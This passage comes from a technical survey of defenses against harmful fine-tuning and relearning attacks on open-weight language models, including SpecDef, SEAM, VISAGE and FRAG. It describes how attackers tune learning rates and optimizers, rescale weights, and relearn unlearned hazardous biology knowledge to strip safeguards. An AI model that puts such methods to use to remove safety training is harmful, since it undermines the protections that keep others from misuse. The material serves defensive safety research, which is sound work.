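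Finding good settings can cost far more than the final run. A 40-trial search with up to 1,024 steps per trial takes at most about 41,000 steps, or roughly $800 at the same price. A defense might therefore hinder attackers more by making successful settings rare than by slowing each run. The defenses tested on Llama models seem unlikely to do this, because all four of the higher rates in the sweep worked.

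Alignment-stage defenses are more promising when the provider runs the fine-tuning. TamperBench's weakened attack is a reasonable stand-in for that setting, since a provider can cap the number of training steps and filter out much of the openly harmful data. Under this attack, Booster protects Qwen3-8B well enough to be useful, but not Llama-3-8B. The cap matters because Booster's protection weakened in the original experiments as the customer's dataset grew.

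A provider can also set a low learning rate. At the lowest rate in the sweep, NPO, TAR and RepNoise withstood 510 steps of the attack on the biology questions, while the undefended model failed after 93. Honest customers would have to fine-tune at that rate too, and neither study measured how well that works.

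## Steep landscapes as a defense: slowing the attacker's training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues propose making the loss steeper rather than flatter, because anyone who trains a model with a steep loss has to take small steps. Their argument and the case for SAM are mostly about different losses, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Why steepness limits the learning rate

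If a loss has curvature $c$ in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta c$. If $\eta c$ is above 2, the distance grows at every step and training diverges. The weights normally share one learning rate, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them.

Suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a learning rate of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance to the minimum in the flatter direction takes about 460 steps. If the steeper curvature were 10,000, the learning rate would have to be about 0.0001, and the same progress would take about 46,000 steps.

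The smoothness constant $M$ expresses this limit for a general loss. It is the smallest number for which

$$\|\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w')\|\le M\,\|w-w'\|$$

holds for every pair of weight settings, where $h$ is the attacker's loss. $M$ is at least as large as the highest curvature anywhere, and the standard safe learning rate is $1/M$. Rosati and colleagues use two textbook results about how many steps $k$ are enough. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Ordinary gradient descent finds a point with slope at most $\epsilon$ within

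$$k=\frac{M^2D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. On a convex loss, Nesterov's accelerated method gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss in

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2MD^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. Making the loss ten times steeper multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by about 3.

Rosati and colleagues consider two other ways to slow an attacker. The developer could leave the model in a bad local minimum, but these are rare in deep networks and hard to find. The developer could also start the attacker further from the solution, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise $M$. They argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work because it lowers $M$, which lets the attacker take larger steps.

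These formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps an attacker needs, but a defender needs a lower bound. On the one-dimensional loss $\tfrac12Mx^2$, for example, gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/M$ reaches the minimum in one step, however large $M$ is. Steepness slows training only when steep directions limit progress in flatter ones, or when the required learning rate is so small that the updates are lost to limited numerical precision. Rosati and colleagues rely on the precision limit, and report that many language models stop learning at rates below about $10^{-6}$.

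### How SpecDef raises the curvature

Their method, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), needs no training. It uses the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input along different directions. For a few selected layers, SpecDef does the following:

1. Multiply the largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and the layer into $W'=U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
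2. Insert a new layer directly after it, $C=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$, which shrinks the same directions again.

Since $CW'=W$, the model's outputs stay the same. The curvature changes because the new layer receives very large inputs, so a tiny change to its weights has a large effect. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the maximum curvature that grows in proportion to the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The bound also depends on how well that matrix aligns with the rest of the network, and it can be weak for some layers.

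A model with a single weight of 2 and an input of 1 shows the effect. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, SpecDef replaces the weight with 20,000, followed by a second weight of 0.0001. For a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to the second weight is $20{,}000^2$, or 400 million, compared with 1 for the original weight. Gradient descent then diverges unless the learning rate is below about $5\times10^{-9}$.

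Adam behaves differently because its steps depend little on the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an Adam step changes the original model's output by about $10^{-6}$. With $\alpha=10$, the two weights are 20 and 0.1, and a step on the second weight changes the output by about 20 times as much. With $\alpha=10^6$, a single step can double the output or reduce it to zero. A small multiplier should therefore help an attacker who uses Adam, and only a very large one should stop them.

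### Utility and resistance

Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. The inserted layers add weights, and protecting every layer can double the model's size. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores on general tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag changed by at most one point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. They changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five random layers, then trained the model on biology questions at the five learning rates they had used to compare existing defenses. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% accuracy after 120 steps at the lowest rate and after about 30 at the others. Although the theory is about slowing training, every run with SpecDef at $\alpha=10{,}000$ ended within about 20 steps with the model broken, meaning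 that it had become at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. Its accuracy was then around 20%.

The results for harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails are less reassuring. At the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model took 293 steps to become harmful. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, runs ended after only 33 steps on average, and at least one of the three produced a harmful model that still worked. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, at least one run succeeded at four of the five learning rates, again far sooner than without the defense, so choosing too small a value is worse than using no defense. At $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$, every run broke the model. In a repeat with other random layers, every run broke the model at $\alpha=10{,}000$, so the multiplier a developer needs seems to depend on which layers SpecDef changes.

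Optimizers that adjust for curvature didn't remove the protection. The most successful, Muon, trained the biology model in 140 steps at $\alpha=1{,}000$, compared with 316 without SpecDef, but it broke the model in every run at $\alpha=100{,}000$.

SpecDef also blocks harmless training, which is a serious drawback for an open-weight model because many people download one to fine-tune it. A developer who wanted to prevent all fine-tuning could keep the weights private. Rosati and colleagues recommend the method mainly against accidental removal of safeguards. They prove that an informed attacker can restore fast training with resources that grow linearly with the size of the model.

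### Slowing only the harmful training

A more useful defense would slow training on harmful data without slowing other training. Rosati and colleagues point to *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, by Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), for such a defense. The condition number, the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, is a better target than steepness alone because it reflects how much the steep directions slow training along the flat ones. In the one-direction example, it is always 1, however steep the loss is. This kind of immunization aims for a high condition number on harmful data and a low one on benign data. The strong relearning result from Nguyen and colleagues can't be credited to conditioning alone, because their NPO variant also used a plateau term.

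Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, apply the same idea to unlearning. They measure relearning by adding up, over all training steps, how far the error on the forget set is above its final value. A model that relearns slowly accumulates a large total, which they call the relearning convergence delay. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they show that

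$$0\le\text{delay}\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\left(\ell-\ell_{best}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest curvatures, $\ell$ is the prediction loss on the forget set after unlearning, and $\ell_{best}$ is the lowest loss that relearning can reach.

The bound comes from a geometric series. With a condition number of $\kappa$, each step removes at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the remaining excess loss, so the excess summed over all steps is at most $\kappa$ times its initial value. If the initial excess is 3 and $\kappa$ is 100, the delay is at most 300. The lower limit on the delay is still zero, so increasing the condition number makes slow relearning possible but doesn't guarantee it.

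The unlearning method raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. At every step, it also shrinks the weights slightly and adds random noise like that used to initialize a network. Tran and Woo assume that the condition number falls during training, so moving the weights partway back towards random values should raise it.

When image classifiers relearned by gradient descent, the method produced long delays and kept accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the forget set. It did worse on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Tran and Woo used Adam for relearning there because gradient descent alone can't train the model. Adding both parts of the method to two existing ways of unlearning nude images shortened the delay by about 4%, from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo attribute this reversal to Adam's dynamics. They didn't test language models,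 but people usually fine-tune those with Adam too, so the Stable Diffusion result is probably more relevant to them.

### SEAM: tying harmful training to general damage

With SpecDef, training breaks the model whatever the data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make only harmful training break it. Their method, SEAM, changes how each of the attacker's training steps affects the rest of the model, without changing the learning rate.

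Write $g_a$ for the gradient on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the gradient on ordinary instruction data. SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

$$\ell_{sd}(w)=\frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

Minimizing this pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a step of $-\eta g_a$, the loss on ordinary data changes by about $-\eta\,g_a^\top g_b$, which is positive when the gradients are opposed. Each step that makes the model more harmful should therefore also reduce its capability.

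SEAM adds two more terms. One raises the harmful loss, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, which also keeps its general abilities from collapsing during SEAM's own training. An exact gradient of the cosine would need second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the difference between gradients at nearby weights, much as Fan and colleagues estimate curvature. Training took about 20% longer than with Booster.

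Unlike SpecDef, SEAM leaves the model trainable. Llama-2-7B with SEAM averaged 50.8% accuracy on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning on SST2, AG News or GSM8K, its accuracy was within 1.5 points of the ordinary model's, and on AlpacaEval it was 3.3 points higher.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to new kinds of harm by training SEAM on seven BeaverTails categories and attacking it with the others. The harmful score here is a classifier's average output, and ability is average accuracy on the four general tests.

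| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary model, harmful score | Ordinary model, ability | SEAM, harmful score | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

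Raising the learning rate, which defeated most of the other defenses, made SEAM's model useless. The weakest attack, at $2\times10^{-5}$, was the most successful. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score is above 10 and its ability above 30. The attack met that standard, though it had far less effect than on the ordinary model.

The self-destruction also depends on the data being mostly harmful. When 20% of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest came from Alpaca, SEAM's ability score stayed at 50.8. The defense still worked, with a harmful score of 9.5 compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model, but not by damaging the model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also remained effective against an attack that added a benign training objective. They leave the study of attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's abilities for future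 work.

SEAM shares a weakness with the one-step defenses. Its objective makes the two gradients oppose each other at and near the released weights, but does not keep them opposed further along an attack. The results suggest that the opposition lasts long enough to matter over 250 steps, though SEAM's developers ran these tests themselves, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Reconciling steepness with flatness

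A flatter safety loss makes a safeguard last longer because the weights can move farther before it fails. A steeper loss for the attacker also helps, by reducing how far each training step moves the weights.

In the earlier example of a straight-line attack, a safeguard whose safety loss had curvature $c$ failed once the weights had moved a distance of $\sqrt{2/c}$. That example fixed the length of each step. With gradient descent at a learning rate of $1/M$, each step instead covers $\|\nabla h\|/M$, so if the slope stays constant, the number of steps to failure is

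$$N\approx\frac{M}{\|\nabla h\|}\sqrt{\frac{2}{c}}$$

With $c=100$, $M=1{,}000$ and a slope of 1, the safeguard lasts about 141 steps. Making the safety loss ten times flatter multiplies this by only 3.2, while making the attacker's loss ten times sharper multiplies it by ten, to 1,414. Reducing the attacker's slope extends the safeguard proportionally. Booster does this to first order, though its second-order term also rewards curvature. In this model, SAM, Booster and SpecDef are compatible because each changes a different quantity.

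In a real model, these quantities aren't independent. If a developer rescales the weights to make the slope along the attacker's path 10 times larger, both curvatures along that path become 100 times larger. If that path is also the steepest direction, the changes cancel and $N$ stays the same. The developer gains only if $M$ comes from steep directions that the attack doesn't use.

Unlearning is a harder case because the developer and the attacker work on almost the same loss. NPO's forget loss is a function of the prediction loss that a relearning attack lowers. Flattening one tends to flatten the other, so the attacker has to move the weights further but might also be able to take larger steps. Rosati and colleagues' objection to naive flattening therefore applies to sharpness-aware unlearning, unless other steep directions still limit the learning rate.

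In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues make a qualified case that flatness can slow the attacker's training. They looked for signs that existing defenses, including NPO with SAM, had made the loss steeper by enlarging the weights' singular values, and found none. In the runs where RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff withstood the attack, the gradient became very small and the loss stopped changing. They suggest that these models are flat only for the harmful data, because that data's signals line up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch. Steep directions elsewhere in these models would keep the attacker from compensating with a higher learning rate.

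They infer this alignment from training behavior rather than measuring it, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. Rosati and colleagues interpret the success of their rescaling attack as evidence that the defenses relied on flatness. But the same rescaling also cut the undefended model's training from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect is unrelated to the defenses.

Their results with AdaHessian, an optimizer that takes larger steps where it estimates low curvature, are more informative. At the lowest learning rate, it was slower than AdamW on the undefended model, taking 146 steps to AdamW's 93. But against RepNoise it needed only 65 steps, while AdamW hadn't succeeded after 510. We would expect this reversal if RepNoise makes the harmful loss unusually flat. For plain NPO, the results varied too much between runs to draw a conclusion. The comparison doesn't include NPO with SAM, the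 only one of these defenses that explicitly trains for flatness.

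## Whether measured sharpness predicts resistance

A developer with several finished models would like to know which will last longest under attack without attacking them all. If flatness protects a safeguard, the flattest model should take the most fine-tuning steps to fail. Evidence that training with SAM helps doesn't establish this, because SAM can also raise the starting loss on the forget set, weaken general abilities or move the weights further from the original model, and any of these could make an attack take longer.

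Flatness could correlate with resistance without causing it. For example, SAM might make models flatter and also move them further from their original weights, with only the distance slowing an attacker. SAM would then work, and sharpness would correlate with resistance across a mix of SAM-trained and ordinary models. But sharpness wouldn't help a developer choose between two SAM-trained models that had moved equally far. Sharpness might also predict resistance only until developers start optimizing for it. Training might then find weights that score well without slowing an attacker, such as those in the narrow valley that Booster's fixed-length step can fail to detect.

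None of the papers reviewed here measures the sharpness of a safety or forget loss across many finished models and correlates it with their resistance to attack. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* comes closest, but it compared tasks rather than models and used ordinary training rather than attacks. Fan and colleagues' loss plots don't provide a number that could be correlated with resistance. The available evidence is about other predictors, and the one most like sharpness is a score based on random changes to the weights.

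### The safety basin and VISAGE

Peng and colleagues discovered the safety basin by moving a model's weights along a random direction and checking whether it still refused. They scaled the direction separately for each layer $i$,

$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|w_i\|$$

so that a step of $\alpha=0.1$ moves every layer by 10% of the length of its own weight vector. At each of 20 steps along the line, they gave the model 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. All four models they tested (Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B) kept refusing up to some distance and then abruptly stopped. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

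Their VISAGE score summarizes this curve. With $S(\alpha)$ for the attack success rate in percent,

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,100-S(\alpha)\;\big|\;S(\alpha)<100\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. They average the result over three random directions, having found that more directions hardly changed it.

The condition after the bar excludes points where every attack succeeds from the average, so the score measures how deep the basin is and largely ignores how wide it is. Suppose one model refuses everything up to $\alpha=0.1$ and nothing beyond, while another does the same up to 0.4. Both score 100, though the second model's weights can move four times as far before it stops refusing. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work.

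Two of the four models were fine-tuned on harmful examples to test whether VISAGE predicts harm. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 520 prompts.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 85.3 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

The model with the higher score did stay slightly safer, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE successfully measures the risk from fine-tuning. But with two models, a meaningless score would rank them correctly half the time. The attack success rate before fine-tuning gives the same ranking and takes much less computation to measure. The gap after fine-tuning is at most 4 points, between models that had both lost nearly all their safety. There doesn't seem to be a later test of VISAGE on a larger set of models.

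The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the prompt cut the score of an earlier Mistral-7B-Instruct from 74.1 to 20.8. Giving the model Llama 2's system prompt raised its score to 85.7, slightly above Llama 2's own. Anyone who has the weights can choose the prompt, so it's unclear which of these scores should predict resistance.

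A single score also cannot account for the attacker's data. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, attack success stayed near zero, although the starting models were the same. They present VISAGE's lack of assumptions about the fine-tuning data as an advantage. VISAGE uses only random directions, but they acknowledge that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that fine-tuning takes. To plot that path, they use the line from the initial weights to the final ones instead.

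### Distance from the original model

If unlearning barely moves the weights, a relearning attack doesn't have to move them as far to undo it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether the distance the weights move during unlearning predicts resistance to relearning. The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Attacking the retrained model shows how much the attack teaches a model that never saw the forget set, so any recovery beyond that in the unlearned model must come from traces that unlearning left behind.

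The forget set consisted of unusual images, such as atypical aeroplanes, because a classifier can recognize typical ones without having trained on them. Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on these images to around 50%, about the same as the retrained model. Fine-tuning on only the retain set then raised their accuracy on the forgotten images to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

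Siddiqui and colleagues compared a dozen methods and found that those that moved the weights further from the original model generally resisted relearning better. They then increased the distance on purpose. One method adds Gaussian noise to every weight and repairs the model on the retain set, and another rewards distance from the original. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy, so distance may partly measure general damage. The main results are plots, with no correlation coefficient.

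They also tested linear mode connectivity as a predictor by mixing the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions and checking whether performance collapsed at any point. A collapse means that a barrier of high loss separates the two models. Barriers appeared for methods with some resistance and not for the most vulnerable ones, but the distance between the two sets of weights predicted resistance more reliably. A method designed to create a barrier did so without moving the weights very far, and it resisted less well than the two methods that increased distance.

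Distance from the original model also limits how wide a flat region can be, since the forget loss has to rise again before the weights get back to the original. A long distance makes a wide flat region possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the forget loss can still be steep near the model's current weights.

### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that distance can mislead because it doesn't distinguish useful changes from random ones. They instead propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

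For a weight $W_{ij}$ that multiplies input $j$ of a layer, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average size of that input on forget-set and retain-set text. The importance of the weight to each set is

$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights,

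$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The input to the first is four times as large on forget-set text as on retain-set text, and the reverse is true for the second. Then $\mathcal F=(4,\,0.25)$ and $\mathcal R=(0.25,\,4)$. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.94, while changing both equally gives zero, however large the change.

The score is meant to predict relearning because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. If the attacker's data leaves an input near zero, fine-tuning can hardly change the weights attached to it, so the changes unlearning made to those weights will remain. Chen and colleagues note that this argument weakens when the attacker has forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

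They tested FRAG against that stronger attack on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters that had unlearned synthetic profiles from the TOFU benchmark. The attacker made one pass over both the forget and retain sets. They measured the rise in extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of a forgotten answer to complete the rest word for word. The table gives rank correlations with that rise, which should be strongly negative for a good predictor of resistance.

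| Unlearned models | Weight distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without their own pruning method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG did clearly better. If the 30 models were independent, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of −0.58 to −0.89 for its correlation. The interval for distance would run from −0.64 to about zero, so distance may not have predicted anything. But the models come from only five methods, so they aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

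Much of FRAG's success may come from separating two kinds of unlearning. Pruning methods set selected weights to zero, and they scored between 0.4% and 3.2% on the smaller model. Methods that train by gradient descent change nearly all weights slightly, and they scored at most 0.004%. FRAG ranked the gradient-descent methods in the wrong order. Models unlearned with NPO had the lowest score and recovered the least knowledge, while those unlearned with RMU had the highest and recovered the most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely.

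SAM also changes nearly all the weights, so FRAG probably couldn't distinguish NPO with SAM from plain NPO. The comparison includes no SAM-trained models and doesn't measure the sharpness of any unlearned model, so it doesn't show whether sharpness would have predicted resistance better or worse than FRAG.

Curvature appears only in a side experiment on the 15 smaller models. Chen and colleagues replaced FRAG's measure of importance with one based on the Hessian, and the correlation weakened from −0.92 to −0.79. With a measure based on squared gradients, a common approximation to Fisher curvature, the correlation had the wrong sign (+0.57). Both versions use curvature to decide which weights were important, and neither measures how sharp the loss is after unlearning.

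The mode connectivity result from image classifiers did not extend to language models. In 42 of the 46 language models tested, there was no barrier between the original and unlearned weights, so barrier height could not rank those models by resistance.

### Problems in measuring sharpness

SpecDef shows that rescaling a model's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes, and ordinary training can produce milder versions of this by accident. VISAGE removes the difference by scaling each perturbation to the size of the weights, since a 10% change to a weight has the same effect on the output before and after rescaling. But this isn't always an improvement, because an attacker using Adam can disturb the rescaled model more easily, so the right way to scale perturbations depends on the attacker's optimizer. Weight distance has the same problem, because the distance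 needed to produce a given change in behaviour also depends on how the weights are scaled.

Random directions mostly miss the steep ones that attacks seem to use, and the worst direction may be one that no fine-tuning run would follow. A compromise is to measure the slope and curvature along the gradient of a sample attack. This is more realistic but closer to running the attack itself, and a predictor is only useful if it takes less time than the attack. FRAG took 25 seconds on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest relearning attack.

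The distance over which sharpness is measured also matters. In the TOFU experiments, NPO moved the smaller model about 0.75 from its original weights. Fan and colleagues used a SAM radius of 0.01 on a different model. If distances in the two models are at all comparable, sharpness measured at that radius covers only the first 1% or so of the path back to the original weights.

The forget loss can be flat where the loss an attacker descends is not. In the earlier example of a passage that NPO had made $e^{100}$ times less probable, with $\beta=0.05$, the slope of the forget loss was about 75 times smaller than the slope of the prediction loss, which a relearning attack descends. A developer who measured only the forget loss would find a flat region wherever unlearning had lowered the passage's probability enough, regardless of the slope of the prediction loss.

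Attack success rates can also hide a slope. Peng and colleagues made their models' outputs deterministic, so a refusal changes only when another continuation becomes more likely. If the probability of starting with a refusal fell from 0.99 to 0.6, the model would still refuse every time, but the loss on that refusal would rise from 0.01 to 0.51. The way they scored the answers may therefore explain part of the basin's flat floor and sudden edge.

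A path between models that is flat on one metric may not be flat on others. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* found smooth paths between pairs of unlearned models along which scores on the forget and retain sets barely changed, but on one of these paths the privacy-leakage score varied between −100 and +100. Paths also became smoother with larger models and larger forget sets, while unlearning quality got worse, so a smooth landscape can indicate that less was unlearned.

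Broken models distort both measured sharpness and measured resistance. At the ends of Peng and colleagues' perturbation range, Llama 2 produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Halfway to one end, it fluently answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, so the edge of the safety basin at least partly reflects a real loss of safety. The base Llama 2 model sometimes repeated the system prompt, which the keyword check wrongly counted as a refusal.

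A model can also look resistant because it never unlearned anything. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which lowered its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2% and so left almost nothing to relearn. When they then fine-tuned it on the retain set, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points, so by the usual measure it had resisted relearning perfectly. The noisy model was nearly as far from the original as their best unlearned model, so it would also have scored well on weight distance.

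### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare models that are similar in everything except sharpness. A researcher could train about 100 versions of a small model using several unlearning methods, each with and without SAM, at several SAM radii and with several random seeds. The comparison would then include only versions with similar general ability, forget-set accuracy and, most importantly, prediction loss on forget-set text, which can differ even between models with chance-level accuracy.

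Chen and colleagues show how much it can matter to match models on general ability. In one comparison, their pruned model recovered about a tenth as much knowledge as the RMU model, but pruning had also damaged the model more. When they compared versions with about the same general ability, or with the pruned model slightly ahead, the pruned model recovered between a fifth and a half as much, a smaller advantage.

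Before any attack, the researcher would record several kinds of sharpness:

- the average rise in loss under random noise
- the worst rise within a fixed distance, found with several steps of ascent
- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian
- the slope and curvature along the gradient of a sample attack

Each sharpness measurement should cover the forget loss and the prediction loss, in absolute units and relative to the size of each layer. The other predictors of resistance to compare with sharpness would be weight distance, FRAG, the starting prediction loss, and the condition number from Tran and Woo's bound on relearning.

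The outcome would be the number of steps to failure under the best attack found for each model across several learning rates, optimizers and seeds. The optimizer can determine whether an attack works at all. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain gradient descent recovered nothing at a learning rate where Adagrad, an adaptive optimizer, recovered most of what RMU had suppressed. Runs that broke the model shouldn't count as successful attacks, and a model that survives the longest run should be recorded as lasting at least that long rather than dropped from the analysis.

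A model retrained without the forget set would show how much of the recovery is new learning. After an attack of ten passes over the forget and retain sets, the retrained TOFU model had an extraction strength of 0.37, although it had never seen the forgotten profiles before. Results on one dataset also may not carry over to another. *UNO* (2025) ran relearning attacks on both unlearned and retrained image generators. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Each result came from a single run, but the reversal is a good reason to use at least two forget sets.

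If sharpness predicts steps to failure among models trained the same way, developers could use it to choose which version to release. If it predicts them only when comparing models trained by different methods, it may just indicate which models used SAM. Researchers could test whether flatness explains SAM's benefit by comparing SAM-trained models with equally flat models trained without it. Any remaining advantage for SAM would have to come from something other than flatness. Function-preserving rescaling could provide a further check, since it produces models that behave identically but differ in sharpness.

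The experiment would take a manageable amount of compute for small models. Attacking 100 models at five learning rates, with three seeds per rate, would take 1,500 attacks. At 30 minutes each, they would take 750 hours, or about a month on one graphics card. Longer attacks and more optimizers would multiply that time. The same design would work for refusals, with harmful fine-tuning as the attack and the alignment and harmful losses in place of the forget and prediction losses.
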